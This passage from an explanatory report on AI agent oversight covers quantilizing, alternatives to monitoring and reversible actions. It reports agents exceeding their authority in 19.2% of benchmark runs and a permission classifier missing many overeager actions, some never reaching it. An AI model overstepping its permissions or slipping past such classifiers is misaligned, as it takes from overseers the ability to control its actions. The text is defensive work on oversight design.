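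Today's agents are not safe enough to serve as the trusted distribution. In AuthorizationBench, they exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. With q = 0.1, the upper bound on that rate would be 192%, which guarantees nothing. With q = 0.5, it could still be as high as 38%. To be 95% confident that a distribution causes serious harm in no more than one run in a thousand, someone would have to check about 3,000 runs and find no harm in any of them.

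### What can replace monitoring

Removing a permission comes closest to replacing a monitor, but only for the actions it makes impossible. An agent that may delete temporary files can still delete the wrong ones. The other measures need more support:

| Measure | What still needs checking | Use for irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Use of the remaining permissions, and of any passwords the agent finds | Best where the task doesn't need the action |
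| Asking first | Whether the agent asks, and whether users read the question | Good if questions are rare and clear |
| Satisficing | How the agent reaches its target | Poor on its own |
| Quantilizing | Whether the trusted distribution is safe | Good only if the harm limit is very low |

Automatic approval takes less human effort than asking a person, but it is itself a form of monitoring and misses some overeager actions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its permission classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. Outside testing on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a miss rate of up to 81%, and more than a third of the actions never reached the classifier.

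A principal can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible. If the server keeps deleted files for 30 days, a mistaken deletion may take minutes to fix instead of days, and the agent needs to ask far less often. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that the user can cancel them. Some actions can't be undone, such as publishing private data or deleting the last copy of a file. An agent should have permission to do these things only if it needs to, and a person should have to approve each one.
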